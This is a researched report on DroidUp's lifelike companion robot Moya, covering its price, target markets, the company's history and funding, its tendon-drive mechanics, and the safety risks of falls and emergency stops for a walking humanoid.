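# DroidUp's plans to sell the humanoid robot Moya for healthcare, education, customer service and companionship

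## What is Moya, and what does DroidUp plan to sell?

Moya is a lifelike walking robot from DroidUp, a Shanghai company also known by its Chinese name, Zhuoyide. It has warm silicone skin, a face that can smile and maintain eye contact, and roughly the proportions of an adult woman. DroidUp first showed it on 30 January 2026. Sales were to begin in late 2026 at a reported price of about 1.2 million yuan (roughly $173,000). The company is aiming Moya at customers who want a robot to receive visitors, look after older people, keep young people company or perform. It does not offer Moya for factory work.

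A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with a head, a trunk, arms and usually legs. Many makers deliberately give their humanoids a mechanical or cartoonish look. DroidUp belongs to a smaller group that builds lifelike humanoids, which have skin, hair and a moving face and are meant to look very much like people. Moya is also a social robot, meaning that its main job is to interact with people rather than to move or make things.

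DroidUp also describes Moya as embodied AI. Thu Thao (2026), in *China debuts world's first biomimetic AI robot with humanlike gait*, explains the term as AI that can perceive, reason and physically interact with the real world, unlike other AI, which works only in digital space. The Lingang government, which runs a development area in Shanghai, says China's 2025 Government Work Report highlighted embodied AI, and calls humanoid robotics a perfect example of it.

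DroidUp calls Moya "the world's first fully biomimetic embodied intelligent robot". Robot makers use "biomimetic", like "bionic", to mean imitating a living body. *全球首款完全仿生机器人Moya进化登场*, an unsigned ITBear科技资讯 article from June 2026 that reads like company material, gives DroidUp's definition of "fully biomimetic". The robot must have a body light and safe enough to be near people, express itself naturally, respond to emotion, start interactions on its own and follow their context. "World's first" is best read as advertising, because DroidUp wrote the definition that it says Moya is the first to meet.

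### The showing in January 2026

DroidUp unveiled Moya at the opening of its new headquarters and showroom in Zhangjiang Robotics Valley, according to eWeek's *China Unveils World's First 'Biomimetic AI Robot' Capable of Human-Like Walking* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *165 cm, 32 kg... "Moya, It's Unsettling Because It Looks Too Human"* gives the exact date, which it took from the website Interesting Engineering.

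Zhangjiang Robotics Valley is an industrial park in Shanghai's Zhangjiang Science City. Its priorities are medical robots, specialised industrial robots and service robots, along with their components and control software (International Services Shanghai, *Zhangjiang Robotics Valley*, 2024). By December 2025 about 100 companies had moved in, according to a manager at the firm that runs the park (quoted in International Services Shanghai, *Robot valley forges alliances to fuel robotics innovation*, 2025).

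BGR's *This New Chinese Robot Brings The Uncanny Valley To Your Home*, which is based partly on a DroidUp press release, reports that visitors to the opening saw several Moyas with slightly different faces, and some other new DroidUp robots that attracted much less notice. Shanghai Eye, part of the state-owned Shanghai Media Group, and the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, both published video of Moya. In the newspaper's footage, Moya smiles, nods, makes eye contact and walks, somewhat mechanically.

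Much of the coverage abroad is based on those two videos, the press release and Interesting Engineering's article, so a number that appears in many articles may come from a single source.

Moya stands about 1.65 metres tall and weighs about 32 kilograms, perhaps half as much as a person of that height. DroidUp states that the robot's skin stays between 32 and 36 °C and that its walk is 92% accurate compared with a human's. MVSHOP's *DroidUp · MOYA*, a reseller's listing last checked in August 2026, describes the temperature and walking score as reported values that nobody has independently measured, and marks height and weight as "not disclosed". A reseller is not a strong authority, but it would probably publish the specifications if it could get them. ITBear科技资讯 gave the weight as 30 kilograms in June. DroidUp may have changed the robot's weight, or someone may have rounded the number.

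### The offer

DroidUp is offering a platform more than a single fixed model. *She walks, shows emotion, holds eye contact and is warm* (Thompson, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson, in translation, describing a "modular bionic platform architecture" on which the customer can have "different gender characteristics and appearances". DroidUp puts the most emphasis on the head, which it calls highly customisable. Customers should be able to choose a male or female head, and from different faces, for what is mechanically the same robot. The male version was still a plan in January, according to BGR.

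It is harder to establish how modular Moya is. RoboHorizon, a robotics website, claimed that a buyer can change the exterior without changing the mechanism underneath, and identified the chassis as DroidUp's Walker III. DroidUp had not formally described this platform in its own disclosures, according to tech360.tv.

By June, DroidUp planned to sell complete robots, solutions tailored to a customer's setting, and long-term joint development, according to ITBear科技资讯. A museum that wanted a robot of a historical figure at its entrance, for example, might buy all three. The reports of a 1.2 million yuan price do not break it down, so it is unclear whether a custom face, software or maintenance would cost extra. Several of them call it a starting price, which suggests that some buyers would pay more.

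Journalists who name a source for Moya's price name the South China Morning Post. eWeek attributed the figure to the newspaper's video coverage, and Asia Business Daily also credited the newspaper. The video may well be the 71-second South China Morning Post clip linked in the reprint of Thompson's article. DroidUp issued a press release at the time and posted on the Chinese messaging platform WeChat, the source of the picture in Financial News' *254 Million Won... Skin as Warm as a Human* (2026), but what journalists quote from the company concerns faces, heads and gait. Somebody at DroidUp presumably gave the newspaper the price, though no outlet has quoted a named person stating it.

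The sale date is slightly better sourced. Asia Business Daily, again citing the South China Morning Post, says Moya could be released "as early as" the end of 2026. Thompson wrote in February that DroidUp itself expected to roll out the robot that year.

DroidUp does not appear to have published a price list. Asia Business Daily reported after the showing that the company had not officially announced a final price or a detailed sales schedule. Six months later, MVSHOP still labelled the $173,000 as an indicative figure from press coverage and told buyers that only DroidUp could confirm a quote. It offered no checkout because it had no validated stock or distribution agreement. In July, *99万的仿生陪伴机器人，泡沫有多大？*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), placed Moya in a class of full-body lifelike robots that cost around a million yuan each. That is consistent with the January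 figure but does not confirm it. The 1.2 million yuan is therefore a good guide to the scale of the price, but not to what any particular customer would pay.

### What DroidUp wants Moya to do

In December 2025, seven weeks before the showing, DroidUp's founder, Li Qingdu, described a narrower business to a partner conference. Li said the company would concentrate on selling services to other businesses from 2025 to 2027. The examples were performances for cultural tourism, security patrols, and research and education. International Services Shanghai's report of the speech doesn't mention care or companionship.

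By February, the South China Morning Post had reported that DroidUp was aiming Moya at healthcare, education and commercial premises, and most other outlets followed its account. According to eWeek, the company reasoned that appearance, body language and sustained interaction matter more in these places than speed or strength. TechRadar's *The world's first 'biomimetic AI robot' just strolled in* added daily companionship to the list. It also quoted a DroidUp statement about "public service scenarios" in train stations, banks, museums and shopping malls, where robots would answer enquiries, give directions and introduce information. TechRadar applied that statement to "robots like Moya", but DroidUp may have written it about its humanoids in general.

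The first reports contradict one another on whether Moya is meant for private homes. Asia Business Daily reported that DroidUp planned a household robot that would also work in healthcare and education. TechSpot wrote that the company saw Moya as more than just a domestic robot, while eWeek wrote that DroidUp was not positioning it as a household gadget at all. All three seem to be paraphrasing the same coverage, and a phrase such as "not solely a domestic robot", which Interesting Engineering used, can be paraphrased to include home use or to exclude it.

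DroidUp gave a clearer list of uses in the summer. An unsigned promotional article in ITBear科技资讯 set out four on 18 June, after the company had exhibited Moya at a trade conference in Zhangjiang. The article would be weak evidence by itself, but two weeks later Li named the same four in an interview with the business outlet Yicai. *仿生机器人订单超预期，机器陪伴经济价值几何？* (胡, 2026) lists them as high-end reception, health and elder care, education, and entertainment based on existing characters, all for business customers. Li also claimed in the interview to have more than 1,000 robots on order.

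| Use | As first reported, early 2026 | As restated, June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reception and public service | Commercial premises; stations, banks, museums and malls | "High-end" reception, with consistent service and a warm manner |
| Health and care | Healthcare in general, with aged care as one hope | Elder care: easing loneliness and assisting with nursing |
| Education | Education, with no task specified | A patient listener for teenagers, offering company and emotional support |
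| Entertainment | Not mentioned | Giving virtual idols and game characters a body, so that fans can meet them |
| Private homes | Reports conflict | Two to three years away |

Entertainment is the only clear addition, and it is close to the tourism performances in the December plan. Healthcare has narrowed to elder care, and the list no longer names stations, banks, museums or malls. DroidUp has not publicly ruled them out, and a bank lobby could count as high-end reception, but a company that leads with "high-end" is probably targeting hotels and corporate showrooms before railway stations. The security patrols of December 2025 never became part of the plan for Moya.

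The description of Moya's role in education changed between February and June. In February, a reader could reasonably have pictured Moya helping to teach a class. The June description is of a listener who puts no pressure on young people, which is a form of companionship. The elder-care entry also begins with loneliness. So although "daily companion" is no longer a separate use, companionship is a large part of what DroidUp would be selling under two of its four headings. Institutions would buy the robot for teenagers or older people to use.

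According to the June article, the DroidUp team is refining Moya in commercial settings before homes, because household use raises questions of standards as well as technology. 胡 also found the company cautious about selling to consumers. February reports that Moya was coming to homes now look premature.

### Errors in circulation

The most misleading mistake is the price in da Costa's *Moya Biometric Robot Has 92% Human Walking Accuracy & Body Heat*, which gives it as about $9,000, roughly a twentieth of the real price, and suggests families as buyers. The error may come from confusing Chinese yuan with Japanese yen, which share the sign ¥. TechRadar printed the price as "¥1.2 million", and tech360.tv reported that amount as Japanese yen. 1.2 million yen is worth less than $10,000, which is close to da Costa's figure.

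Moya is sometimes wrongly credited to AgiBot, another Shanghai humanoid maker. DroidUp and AgiBot are separate companies in the same park, and International Services Shanghai lists them side by side. Sources also spell DroidUp's name differently. BGR spells the Chinese version "Zhuohide", and the English edition of Asia Business Daily uses "Deuroideueop", a romanization of the Korean spelling of "DroidUp".

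Press reports have dated Moya's debut both too early and too late. BGR put it in January 2025, a year too early. eWeek covered the event in February 2026, but its April article, *China's $170K 'Social Companion' Robot Draws Awe, Unease Worldwide* (2026), said Moya had debuted "this month". In *Moya* (Olivier, 2026), published on 2 October 2026, the French site Journal du Geek presented the machine as a new Chinese robot. Neither of the later articles is evidence of a second launch. The only later appearance that may have shown something new was at the June trade conference, where DroidUp exhibited what ITBear科技资讯 called an evolved Moya.

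## Who is DroidUp, and how did it come to sell a lifelike robot?

DroidUp grew out of university research on walking robots. Li Qingdu, its founder and chief executive, is a professor at the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology and has worked on humanoids for about 20 years. His early robots were notable for their long walking range and low weight. Work on lifelike appearance began in 2021 through a partnership with a drama school.

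### From a record walk to a company

In November 2015 a robot from Li's team, Xingzhe No. 1, walked 134.03 kilometres over two days and three nights, breaking a Guinness World Record that Cornell University had held. It used 0.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity (Zhang, 2025, *Safety and Scenario Adaptation Are Key to Unlocking Humanoid Robot Mass Production*). The robot averaged between 2 and 3 kilometres an hour and used about 6 watt-hours for each kilometre, roughly a third of the energy in a smartphone battery.

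Low energy use also helps keep a robot light. Batteries are heavy, and a heavier robot needs stronger motors, which drain the battery faster. The fourth version of Li's next humanoid, Xiaobei, stood 1.6 metres tall, weighed 28 kilograms and ran for up to six hours on a charge. Moya's reported height and weight are close to those figures, so DroidUp had earlier work to build on when it promised a walking robot light enough for an adult to lift.

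Li founded the company in 2021 as Shenzhen Xingzhe Robotics Technology. It now does its main research in Shanghai, and a subsidiary in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, works on mass production.

The university connection at first made it harder for DroidUp to raise money. Liao Yuqing, who directs the university's technology transfer centre, said investors liked the team and its technology but hesitated because the company shared some of its intellectual property with the university and its research teams. In 2024 the university changed its rules, and Li's team obtained full ownership of one patent and one proprietary technology. In return, DroidUp agreed to pay 10% of their assessed value. This was half the normal rate because the company is registered in the university's science park. Two months later, DroidUp had raised 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

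### Walkers and a drama student

DroidUp released Walker II in 2024 and entered it in a half-marathon for humanoids in Beijing on 19 April 2025. Robots from more than 20 companies took part, and six completed the 21 kilometres. Qiao (2025) reported in *World's First Android Half Marathon in Beijing Sparks Investor Interest* that Walker II came third. The rules let teams change batteries or substitute another robot for a time penalty. Li told Qiao that Walker II had needed the fewest battery changes of any competitor. Li later told Zhang that the team had only wanted to finish without a battery change and had not been aiming for a ranking. Neither journalist gives the number of changes, so it is unclear whether the team managed that. Third place is still decent evidence that the legs were reliable, though a road race doesn't test a robot's face or conversation.

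Walker III followed in July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It was 1.7 metres tall and weighed 38 kilograms, and DroidUp claimed it was over 20% lighter than comparable robots and used half as much energy. Moya reportedly uses the same chassis but is supposed to be about 6 kilograms lighter, even with its skin and lifelike head. DroidUp may have made the frame lighter, or it may be imprecise about weights, since Li put its 1.7-metre robot at "around 30 kilograms" in the same Zhang interview.

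At the same conference, the Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted another DroidUp robot, Xueba 01, as a doctoral student in drama, film and television. "Xueba" is Chinese slang for a star student. Work on the robot began in 2021, when the academy and Li's university signed a cooperation agreement. Li founded DroidUp the same year. According to China Daily's *Humanoid robot enrolls in doctoral drama program* (2025), Li's university team developed the robot, DroidUp manufactured it, and Yang Qingqing, a professor at the academy, designed its appearance and became its academic adviser. The four-year programme includes stage role-play, movement and expression, and Xueba 01 is supposed to attend classes with human doctoral students.

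Enrolling a robot for a doctorate is good publicity, but the collaboration matters more than the degree. It put engineers who knew about walking in contact with people who work on gesture, expression and appearance. Li told China Daily that the team wanted something like a "bionic man" with realistic looks, expressions and movements. The commercial argument was that dozens of shows may exhaust a human performer but not a robot. Li also thought a robot that learned to perform well could provide "emotional values" and long-term companionship.

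By the summer of 2025, DroidUp had a light walking body and a separate project on lifelike performance. Its MWC Shanghai exhibitor profile, *Shanghai DroidUp Co., Ltd*, lists a general humanoid platform and an "ultra-realistic facial expression robot" as separate products. Moya looks like an attempt to combine the two.

### Investors and partners

On 4 February 2026, five days after unveiling Moya, DroidUp announced that it had raised nearly 100 million yuan. Gasgoo's *DroidUp Secures Nearly 100 Million Yuan Financing* names two lead investors, the Shanghai Pudong Leading Area Investment Center and Shanghai Zhangjiang Sci-Tech Venture Capital. The Henan Ketou Industrial Development Investment Fund and others took part.

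All three named funds are linked to the state and come from the places where DroidUp operates: Zhangjiang, the surrounding Pudong district of Shanghai, and Henan. Local governments in China often invest in companies they want to keep or attract, so these funds probably invested to support local industry as well as to back lifelike robots. Their investment is weaker evidence of demand for Moya than one by a hotel group or a chain of care homes would be.

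Two industrial companies joined as strategic investors. One was Qingdao Zhenghe Industrial, a maker of drive chains that uses the English name Choho. The other belongs to the group around Xiamen Solex Technology, which makes kitchen and bathroom fittings. International Services Shanghai reported that Choho had already helped to launch the DroidUp Ecosystem Accelerator in December 2025. The programme is meant to help partners develop components, bring products to market and find places to use them. As manufacturers, the two investors are more likely to be useful to DroidUp as suppliers than as customers for Moya.

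Zhang called the 100 million yuan DroidUp raised in 2024 a "Series A", while Gasgoo called the 2026 money a "Pre-A+" round. Chinese start-ups normally raise Pre-A and Pre-A+ money before their Series A, so the labels are out of order. These are almost certainly two separate rounds, well over a year apart, and "Series A" was most likely a loose description of an earlier stage. "Pre-A+" is the safer label because Gasgoo was reporting DroidUp's own announcement. On this reading, DroidUp has disclosed about 200 million yuan of investment and has not yet raised a Series A. It does not appear to have announced another round since February.

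That is not much money for a Chinese robot maker in 2026. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) counted 322 deals worth 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of the year. The average deal was about 290 million yuan, roughly three times DroidUp's, although a few very large rounds probably pull the average up. ROBOTERA (2026), a competitor, announced a round of 1 billion yuan in March. DroidUp's February round was about as much as it would take in from selling 83 Moyas at the reported price.

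DroidUp's list of partners is more impressive than its funding. By December 2025 it included the online retailer JD.com, Huawei's AI-chip business Ascend and the telecoms company ZTE, according to International Services Shanghai. It also included Jingwen Culture and Creative and Anbang Save-Guard, whose names suggest a connection with the tourism performances and security patrols DroidUp was then planning. The report does not explain what any of these companies had agreed to do. Such partnerships can range from joint engineering to the display of a company's logo, so the list is not evidence of any sales.

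### How the target market changed

When DroidUp raised its first 100 million yuan in 2024, it listed its markets as scientific research, education, interactive services and home care. Li and the company then gave several different lists within about six months.

| Date | What Li or DroidUp was discussing | Intended uses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Xueba 01 | Performance, "emotional values", long-term companionship | China Daily |
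| September 2025 | Walker III | Guided tours, inspection, industry, healthcare | Zhang |
| December 2025 | The company's plan for 2025–2027 | Tourism performances, security patrols, research and education | International Services Shanghai |
| February 2026 | How it would spend the new money | "Emotional value" services, including companionship and bringing existing characters to life; elder care | Gasgoo |

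Over the winter, DroidUp began to put its lifelike robot, which has an actor's face, ahead of its plain walking robot. From September onwards, the table shows the company moving from factories and patrols towards emotional uses, but Li was already talking about companionship in August, a month before naming industry as a market. The difference seems to come partly from which robot was under discussion, since the plain one is suited to inspection rounds and the lifelike one to the stage.

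Industrial uses were never very prominent in DroidUp's plans. The 2024 description didn't mention them, and in September Li told Zhang that DroidUp wanted to begin with simple jobs such as guiding and patrolling, do them reliably, and take on harder work later. But the company hasn't dropped industrial uses. The undated MWC Shanghai profile includes them, and "flexible operations" was one of four areas that DroidUp still claimed to cover in February, according to Gasgoo. The company did not disclose how much of the new money would go to companionship or to anything else. The February statement is better evidence of how DroidUp wanted investors to see it than of what its engineers were doing.

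By the summer Li was publicly defending the new priority. Hu (2026), in *DroidUp CEO Warns of Ethical Risks Around Emotional Companion Robots*, reports Li's view that industrial customers scrutinise the return on their investment. With current technology, a robot often doesn't save a factory enough in wages to justify its price. Li added that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had made it relatively easy to deploy robots for emotional companionship, as long as they don't have to do housework.

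In August Li made a similar argument on the video podcast 赛博对话, saying that companionship has an intangible social value, so it does not face the same strict test of profit and can spread faster. Li expected humanoids to enter factories and homes at the same time. In another clip, which 赛博对话 published six days later, Li said there would be demand because ageing parents want more company than their busy grown-up children can provide.

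*机器人伴侣：想象很丰满，现实很骨感* (陈白, 2026), a column in the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer, argues that companionship and personal care are technically much harder than factory work, and that robots do not yet meet expectations even as tools for production. A robot that really kept someone company would need abilities that no robot has. Both this and Li's point could be right, since Li argues only that buyers will accept a companion robot more readily because nobody can easily calculate whether it has paid for itself. In that case, DroidUp would find it easier to make its first sales than to keep its customers satisfied.

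### Strength or retreat?

Moya can be seen as a sensible use of DroidUp's existing skill in building lightweight robots. A light robot is safer near people if it falls or bumps into them, and Li told Zhang that safety should come before everything else in deploying humanoids. Li also said that academics, other companies and investors had doubted the lightweight approach. Low weight is a clear advantage in a reception hall or a care home, though a factory may want a robot that can lift heavy loads. The dates also fit this reading, since the agreement with the Shanghai Theatre Academy was almost five years old when DroidUp showed Moya. The company therefore did not invent its interest in lifelike robots to please investors in 2026.

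The other reading is that DroidUp was retreating from markets where larger competitors were ahead. Asked in the September interview how many Chinese humanoid makers would survive if the bubble burst, Li said that companies that cannot compete with the leaders "can pivot to vertical or specialized scenarios". Li did not apply this advice to DroidUp and, when asked about rankings, denied that the industry had a "first tier" at all, but the advice describes DroidUp's next few months rather well.

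Price competition may also help explain why DroidUp chose to sell a lifelike robot. Li had been warning against a price war since 2023 and told Zhang that about 150,000 yuan was a healthy price for a humanoid. Noetix Robotics, whose robot finished one place ahead of Walker II in Beijing, was selling that robot at the race from 39,900 yuan, and Qiao reported more than 500 orders. Noetix named research, education, tourist guiding and elder care as the main uses, which overlap heavily with DroidUp's. A company with DroidUp's funding would struggle to compete on price, and selling a lifelike robot for 1.2 million yuan avoids that competition.

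There is little sign that DroidUp had a position to retreat from. Li said in September that Walker II was already at work in several settings, but didn't name a factory or any other customer. It would be more accurate to say that DroidUp had two possible products and limited money, and chose to lead with the one that had fewer cheap competitors. The company's earlier work on walking and performance explains how it was able to build Moya. Li's remarks about returns on investment best explain why it promotes Moya most, rather than Walker III.

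DroidUp soon faced competition from a much larger Chinese humanoid maker. UBTECH launched its own range of lifelike companions on 30 June 2026, and Hu reported 13,361 advance orders for them, compared with the 1,079 full-size industrial humanoids UBTECH sold in all of 2025. DroidUp also faces competition in public venues. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, citing the market research firm Counterpoint, attributes most of the growth in humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026 to theme parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot, DroidUp's neighbour in Zhangjiang, had the largest share of those shipments.

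## Do Moya's light body, lifelike face and warm skin suit it to work among people?

Moya's low weight is an advantage for working close to people, but the robot could still hurt someone by falling, and DroidUp does not appear to have published any safety tests. The case for the face and the heated skin is weaker. Psychologists have good evidence that nearly human figures can put people off, though few have tested robots as lifelike as Moya. Researchers have failed to replicate the best-known study linking physical warmth to friendliness.

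### How tendon drive works

Most humanoids have a motor in or beside each main joint. In tendon drive, the motors sit elsewhere in the body and move the limbs by pulling cords, much as muscles in the forearm move the fingers. According to ITBear科技资讯, DroidUp concentrates Moya's motors at the hips and runs high-strength cords across the joints to all four limbs. The article doesn't explain how motors at the hips would drive the arms. The face presumably has its own motors.

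To bend a knee this way, a motor near the hip turns a pulley that winds in a cord. The cord runs down the thigh, crosses the knee and attaches to the shin, so shortening it pulls the shin round. A cord can only pull, so a second one on the other side of the joint has to straighten the leg.

The main benefit is that the limb becomes easier to swing and stop. A limb's moment of inertia is its resistance to being swung, and a small mass *m* at distance *r* from the joint adds *mr*² to it. A 1 kg motor at a knee 0.4 m from the hip adds 1 × 0.4² = 0.16 kg·m² about the hip. The same motor mounted at the hip adds almost none. The difference also affects how hard the leg hits someone. If the leg is straight and 0.8 m long, the knee motor adds as much inertia about the hip as a 0.25 kg weight at the foot.

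Engineers have measured savings of this kind. Li, Fu and Ijspeert (2026), in *Design of a Compact Cable-driven 4-DoF Salamander Robotic Limb*, compared a cable-driven leg with an earlier one that had a motor at every joint. The cable-driven leg weighed 794 grams instead of 997, and its inertia about one hip axis was 31.9% lower. The inertia fell mostly because the heavier motors were moved towards the body, but the leg was lighter mainly because different gearing allowed smaller motors. The leg was also only 23 centimetres long, so the percentages can't be applied to Moya.

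The approach can also work at human scale. *A Universal Wire Testing Machine for Enhancing the Performance of Wire-Driven Robots* (Suzuki, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2025) describes an arm called SAQIEL that matches a human arm's length and force but weighs 1.5 kg, less than half as much. This makes Moya's reported weight more plausible.

ITBear科技资讯 also attributes Moya's efficiency to "coupling" between joints, without giving details. *Friction Characterization of a Cable-Driven Differential Actuation System for Lower-Limb Exoskeletons* (2026) describes one such arrangement in a wearable robot leg, where two motors drive both the hip and the knee through cords. The turning force at the hip is the sum of the two motors' contributions, and the force at the knee is their difference, so equal pulls in the same direction drive only the hip and equal pulls in opposite directions drive only the knee.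 Because either joint can use both motors, each motor can be smaller than if it drove a joint alone.

DroidUp made a similar claim for Walker II. Huanqiu's *赛博朋克护旗手，行者二号机器人双线出击世界人形机器人运动会* (2025) reports that motor coupling reduced the peak power each motor needed, and that the robot could reach almost 3 metres a second. DroidUp has not published equivalent figures for Moya.

eWeek gives a different account of the machinery, in which robots like Moya use artificial muscles and flexible, spine-like structures instead of rigid joints and motors. The article draws this from a Shanghai research centre's work on humanoids in general. ITBear科技资讯's description is more specific to Moya, and it clearly includes motors.

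### The drawbacks of cables

Suzuki and colleagues note that most industrial and research robots still use gears or rigid linkages instead of tendon drive, mainly because its cords are hard to model and therefore hard to control.

Cords can stretch, and a robot that works out the position of its knee from the length of cord it has wound in will then get that position wrong. In an experiment that Suzuki and colleagues cite, a rope of Dyneema, a strong synthetic fibre, stretched by about 15% after an hour under a modest load, while steel rope stretched by less than 1%. Builders can remove much of the stretch by loading the cord before they install it. Suzuki's team hung a weight from 8.2 metres of Dyneema for 12 hours, which lengthened it by 43 centimetres. *Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons* (2023) describes an arm whose heat-treated Dyneema cords stretch by less than 1%.

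Cords also lose tension at each pulley they pass over. Suzuki and colleagues found losses of 2.1% to 8.1% at a pulley 12 millimetres across, depending on the cord and the load. A cord that crossed seven such pulleys would lose about 14% to 45% of its tension. Larger pulleys reduce the loss but take up more space, which is scarce in a robot with a slim adult's proportions.

Both problems make movement less accurate. When Li and colleagues put their small leg under load, the joint with the longest cord strayed up to 5.50° from its target, compared with 2.02° in the leg with a motor at each joint. The cable-driven joint did this even with a sensor on it feeding corrections to the control software. An error of 5.5° at an adult-sized hip could put the foot nearly 8 centimetres out of place. That would be awkward on a staircase, though a robot that greets visitors needs less precision than one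 that assembles electronics.

ITBear科技资讯 claims that tendon drive makes Moya's movement more yielding and prevents rigid shocks in a collision. Tendons do help by making the limbs lighter, but they don't make a robot yield when pushed. That depends largely on the gears between the motor and the tendon. *QDD-MM* (Kawaharazuka, Ribayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared two motor units for tendon-driven robots, an older one geared at 53:1 and a new one at 7.75:1. Pulling the tendon out with hand-like force met about 8 newtons of resistance in the older unit and about 4 in the new one.

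The two units differed much more when letting go. When the researchers cut the commanded pull from 200 newtons to 70, the new unit's pull fell to about 80, but the older unit's fell only to about 160 because friction in its gears stopped the cord from unwinding. A robot with the older kind of unit in its arms could keep squeezing someone's hand after being commanded to relax. DroidUp has not disclosed Moya's gearing, so it is impossible to tell which kind of unit Moya's are closer to.

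Cable wear is less of a worry than it once was. *Cable-Driven Actuation for Highly Dynamic Robotic Systems* (Hwangbo, Tsounis and colleagues, 2018) describes a leg built at ETH Zurich, with a motor at the hip driving the knee by cable, that survived half a million hops. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes a robot hand that opened and closed more than 400,000 times without a cable failure. At one stride a second, half a million strides is only about 139 hours of walking. But no cable broke in either test, and a receptionist robot would stand still for much of its day.

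Maintenance could be the more expensive problem for a buyer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that complicated cord routing made their robotic leg harder to service, even though it had only four joints. A hotel with one Moya is unlikely to employ someone who can re-tension the cords in its knees. DroidUp does not appear to have said how often the cords need adjusting or replacing.

### Collisions, falls and the emergency stop

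At 1 metre a second, a slow walk, a 32 kg robot carries 16 joules of kinetic energy (½*mv*²) and a 70 kg one carries 35. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, notes that a person's body absorbs only part of a robot's energy, depending on how heavy and yielding the body part that gets hit is. Moya's soft outer layers should also spread the force. Bumping into Moya at walking pace would probably be unpleasant rather than dangerous for a healthy adult.

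A fall would be much more dangerous than the walking collision. If Moya's centre of mass dropped by 0.8 metres, the fall would release about 250 joules (32 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m), nearly 16 times the energy of that collision. A 70 kg robot would release about 550 joules, so Moya's low weight still helps, and a colleague could lift it off somebody. But Moya could seriously injure a frail 85-year-old or a small child if it fell on them, and it would often be near such people in a care home or a school.

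Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that a walking humanoid collapses when its power is cut, because it stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints. Cutting power is the usual way to make a machine safe, and it works for a factory arm, which brakes and stops. On a walking humanoid, an ordinary emergency stop button would create a hazard by making the robot fall.

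Ding's team at Siemens built a work cell around a small Unitree G1 humanoid to find out how much of the safety system they could certify. A light curtain detected anyone who entered, and a safety-rated controller sent the robot a wireless command to stand still. Existing standards covered everything up to the moment the command left the controller. The team couldn't certify the robot's reaction, because stopping without falling depends on the same walking software that may have failed. Certifying a robot in a lobby would be harder, because the Siemens cell measured only 3 by 1.5 metres and kept people out, whereas Moya is meant for places where people will walk up to it.

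The day after Moya's unveiling, XPeng's humanoid IRON fell over while standing in a Shenzhen shopping centre during its first public appearance. The fall, which TechRadar treated mainly as comedy, is relevant to Moya because DroidUp has said humanoids could work in places such as shopping centres.

International standards offer buyers little help so far. ISO, the international standards body, has a committee draft on robots that balance themselves, but it covers industrial settings. ISO is also revising its 12-year-old standard for personal care robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the proposed revision covers identifying hazards and assessing risks but sets no limits and proposes no test methods, an omission that the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticises. A hospital that wanted to buy Moya would have to decide for itself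 what counted as safe enough, and it would need data from DroidUp on how often the robot falls, how hard it lands and what it does when someone presses stop.

### Face, skin and software

Videos and photographs confirm some of what DroidUp says about Moya. Other features rest on the company's word, or on articles that repeat it.

| Feature | What footage or photographs show | What DroidUp or press reports claim | What is still unknown |
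|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Smiles, nods, tilts its head | Subtle "micro-expressions"; 25 degrees of freedom in the head, according to da Costa | Number of motors; how well people recognise the expressions |
| Eyes | Appear to hold a person's gaze | A camera behind the eyes lets the robot respond to whoever is facing it | Field of view; performance in crowds or poor light |
| Skin and body | Silicone skin; a rib cage | Skin at 32–36 °C over soft padding | Which areas are heated; how DroidUp cleans and repairs the skin |
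| Conversation | Short exchanges with visitors | "DroidSoul" software combines sight, speech, touch and posture | Delay, error rate, languages, human involvement |

The figure of 25 degrees of freedom in the head may be unreliable, because it comes from the da Costa article that gave Moya's price as $9,000. ITBear科技资讯 claims more than 100 for the whole robot. If each is independent, Moya needs at least 100 motors. Kawaharazuka and colleagues' compact motor unit weighs 0.34 kg, so 100 would weigh 34 kg, more than the entire robot. Motors for eyebrows and fingers are much smaller, so the claim is possible, but DroidUp may be counting joints that can only move together.

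DroidSoul, Moya's software, is supposed to respond to people's behavior as well as answer their questions. According to ITBear科技资讯, Moya watches people as they approach, tilts its head to listen and slows its speech when they hesitate. DroidSoul would have to detect the person, work out from voice and posture how the conversation is going, choose a reply, and then time the face, voice and body to match. Current AI can do each of these steps, but doing them all quickly enough is difficult, and a smile that arrives two seconds late looks wrong. DroidUp does not appear to have named the language model that DroidSoul uses or published any tests of the software.

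Heating Moya's whole body could drain the battery faster than walking does. An adult at rest gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, and keeping a person-sized robot at skin temperature could take power on the same scale. Li Qingdu's record-breaking robot of 2015 needed only about 15 watts to walk. Waste heat from Moya's motors and computers would supply some of the warmth, though, and DroidUp may heat only the face and hands.

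DroidUp has not disclosed several basic specifications, including Moya's battery life and how much it can lift. Lifting is harder for a light robot, however strong its motors are, because a heavy load can tip it over. If a 32 kg robot holds a 20 kg load 0.4 metres in front of it, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 15 centimetres, roughly to the toes, and the robot has to lean back or fall. Moya is therefore very unlikely to be able to lift a patient.

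DroidUp also hasn't said how much of Moya's public behaviour has been remotely controlled. A hidden operator can choose a robot's words or steer its walk, and a short video wouldn't reveal it. There is no evidence that DroidUp used one in January, but buyers need to know, because a robot that needs an operator for half the day saves little labour.

### What "92% human-like" walking measures

DroidUp's best-known number for Moya, 92%, is also the hardest to interpret. TechRadar reports it as an "accuracy rate" and adds that how it was measured is unclear. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Moya Robot Blurs the Line Between Human and Machine* describes it as similarity to natural human gait. eWeek's April article gives "up to 90%" similarity to human motion, which could refer to the whole body, and "up to" could mean that the figure describes only the robot's best moment. DroidUp does not appear to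 have published a method behind any of these figures.

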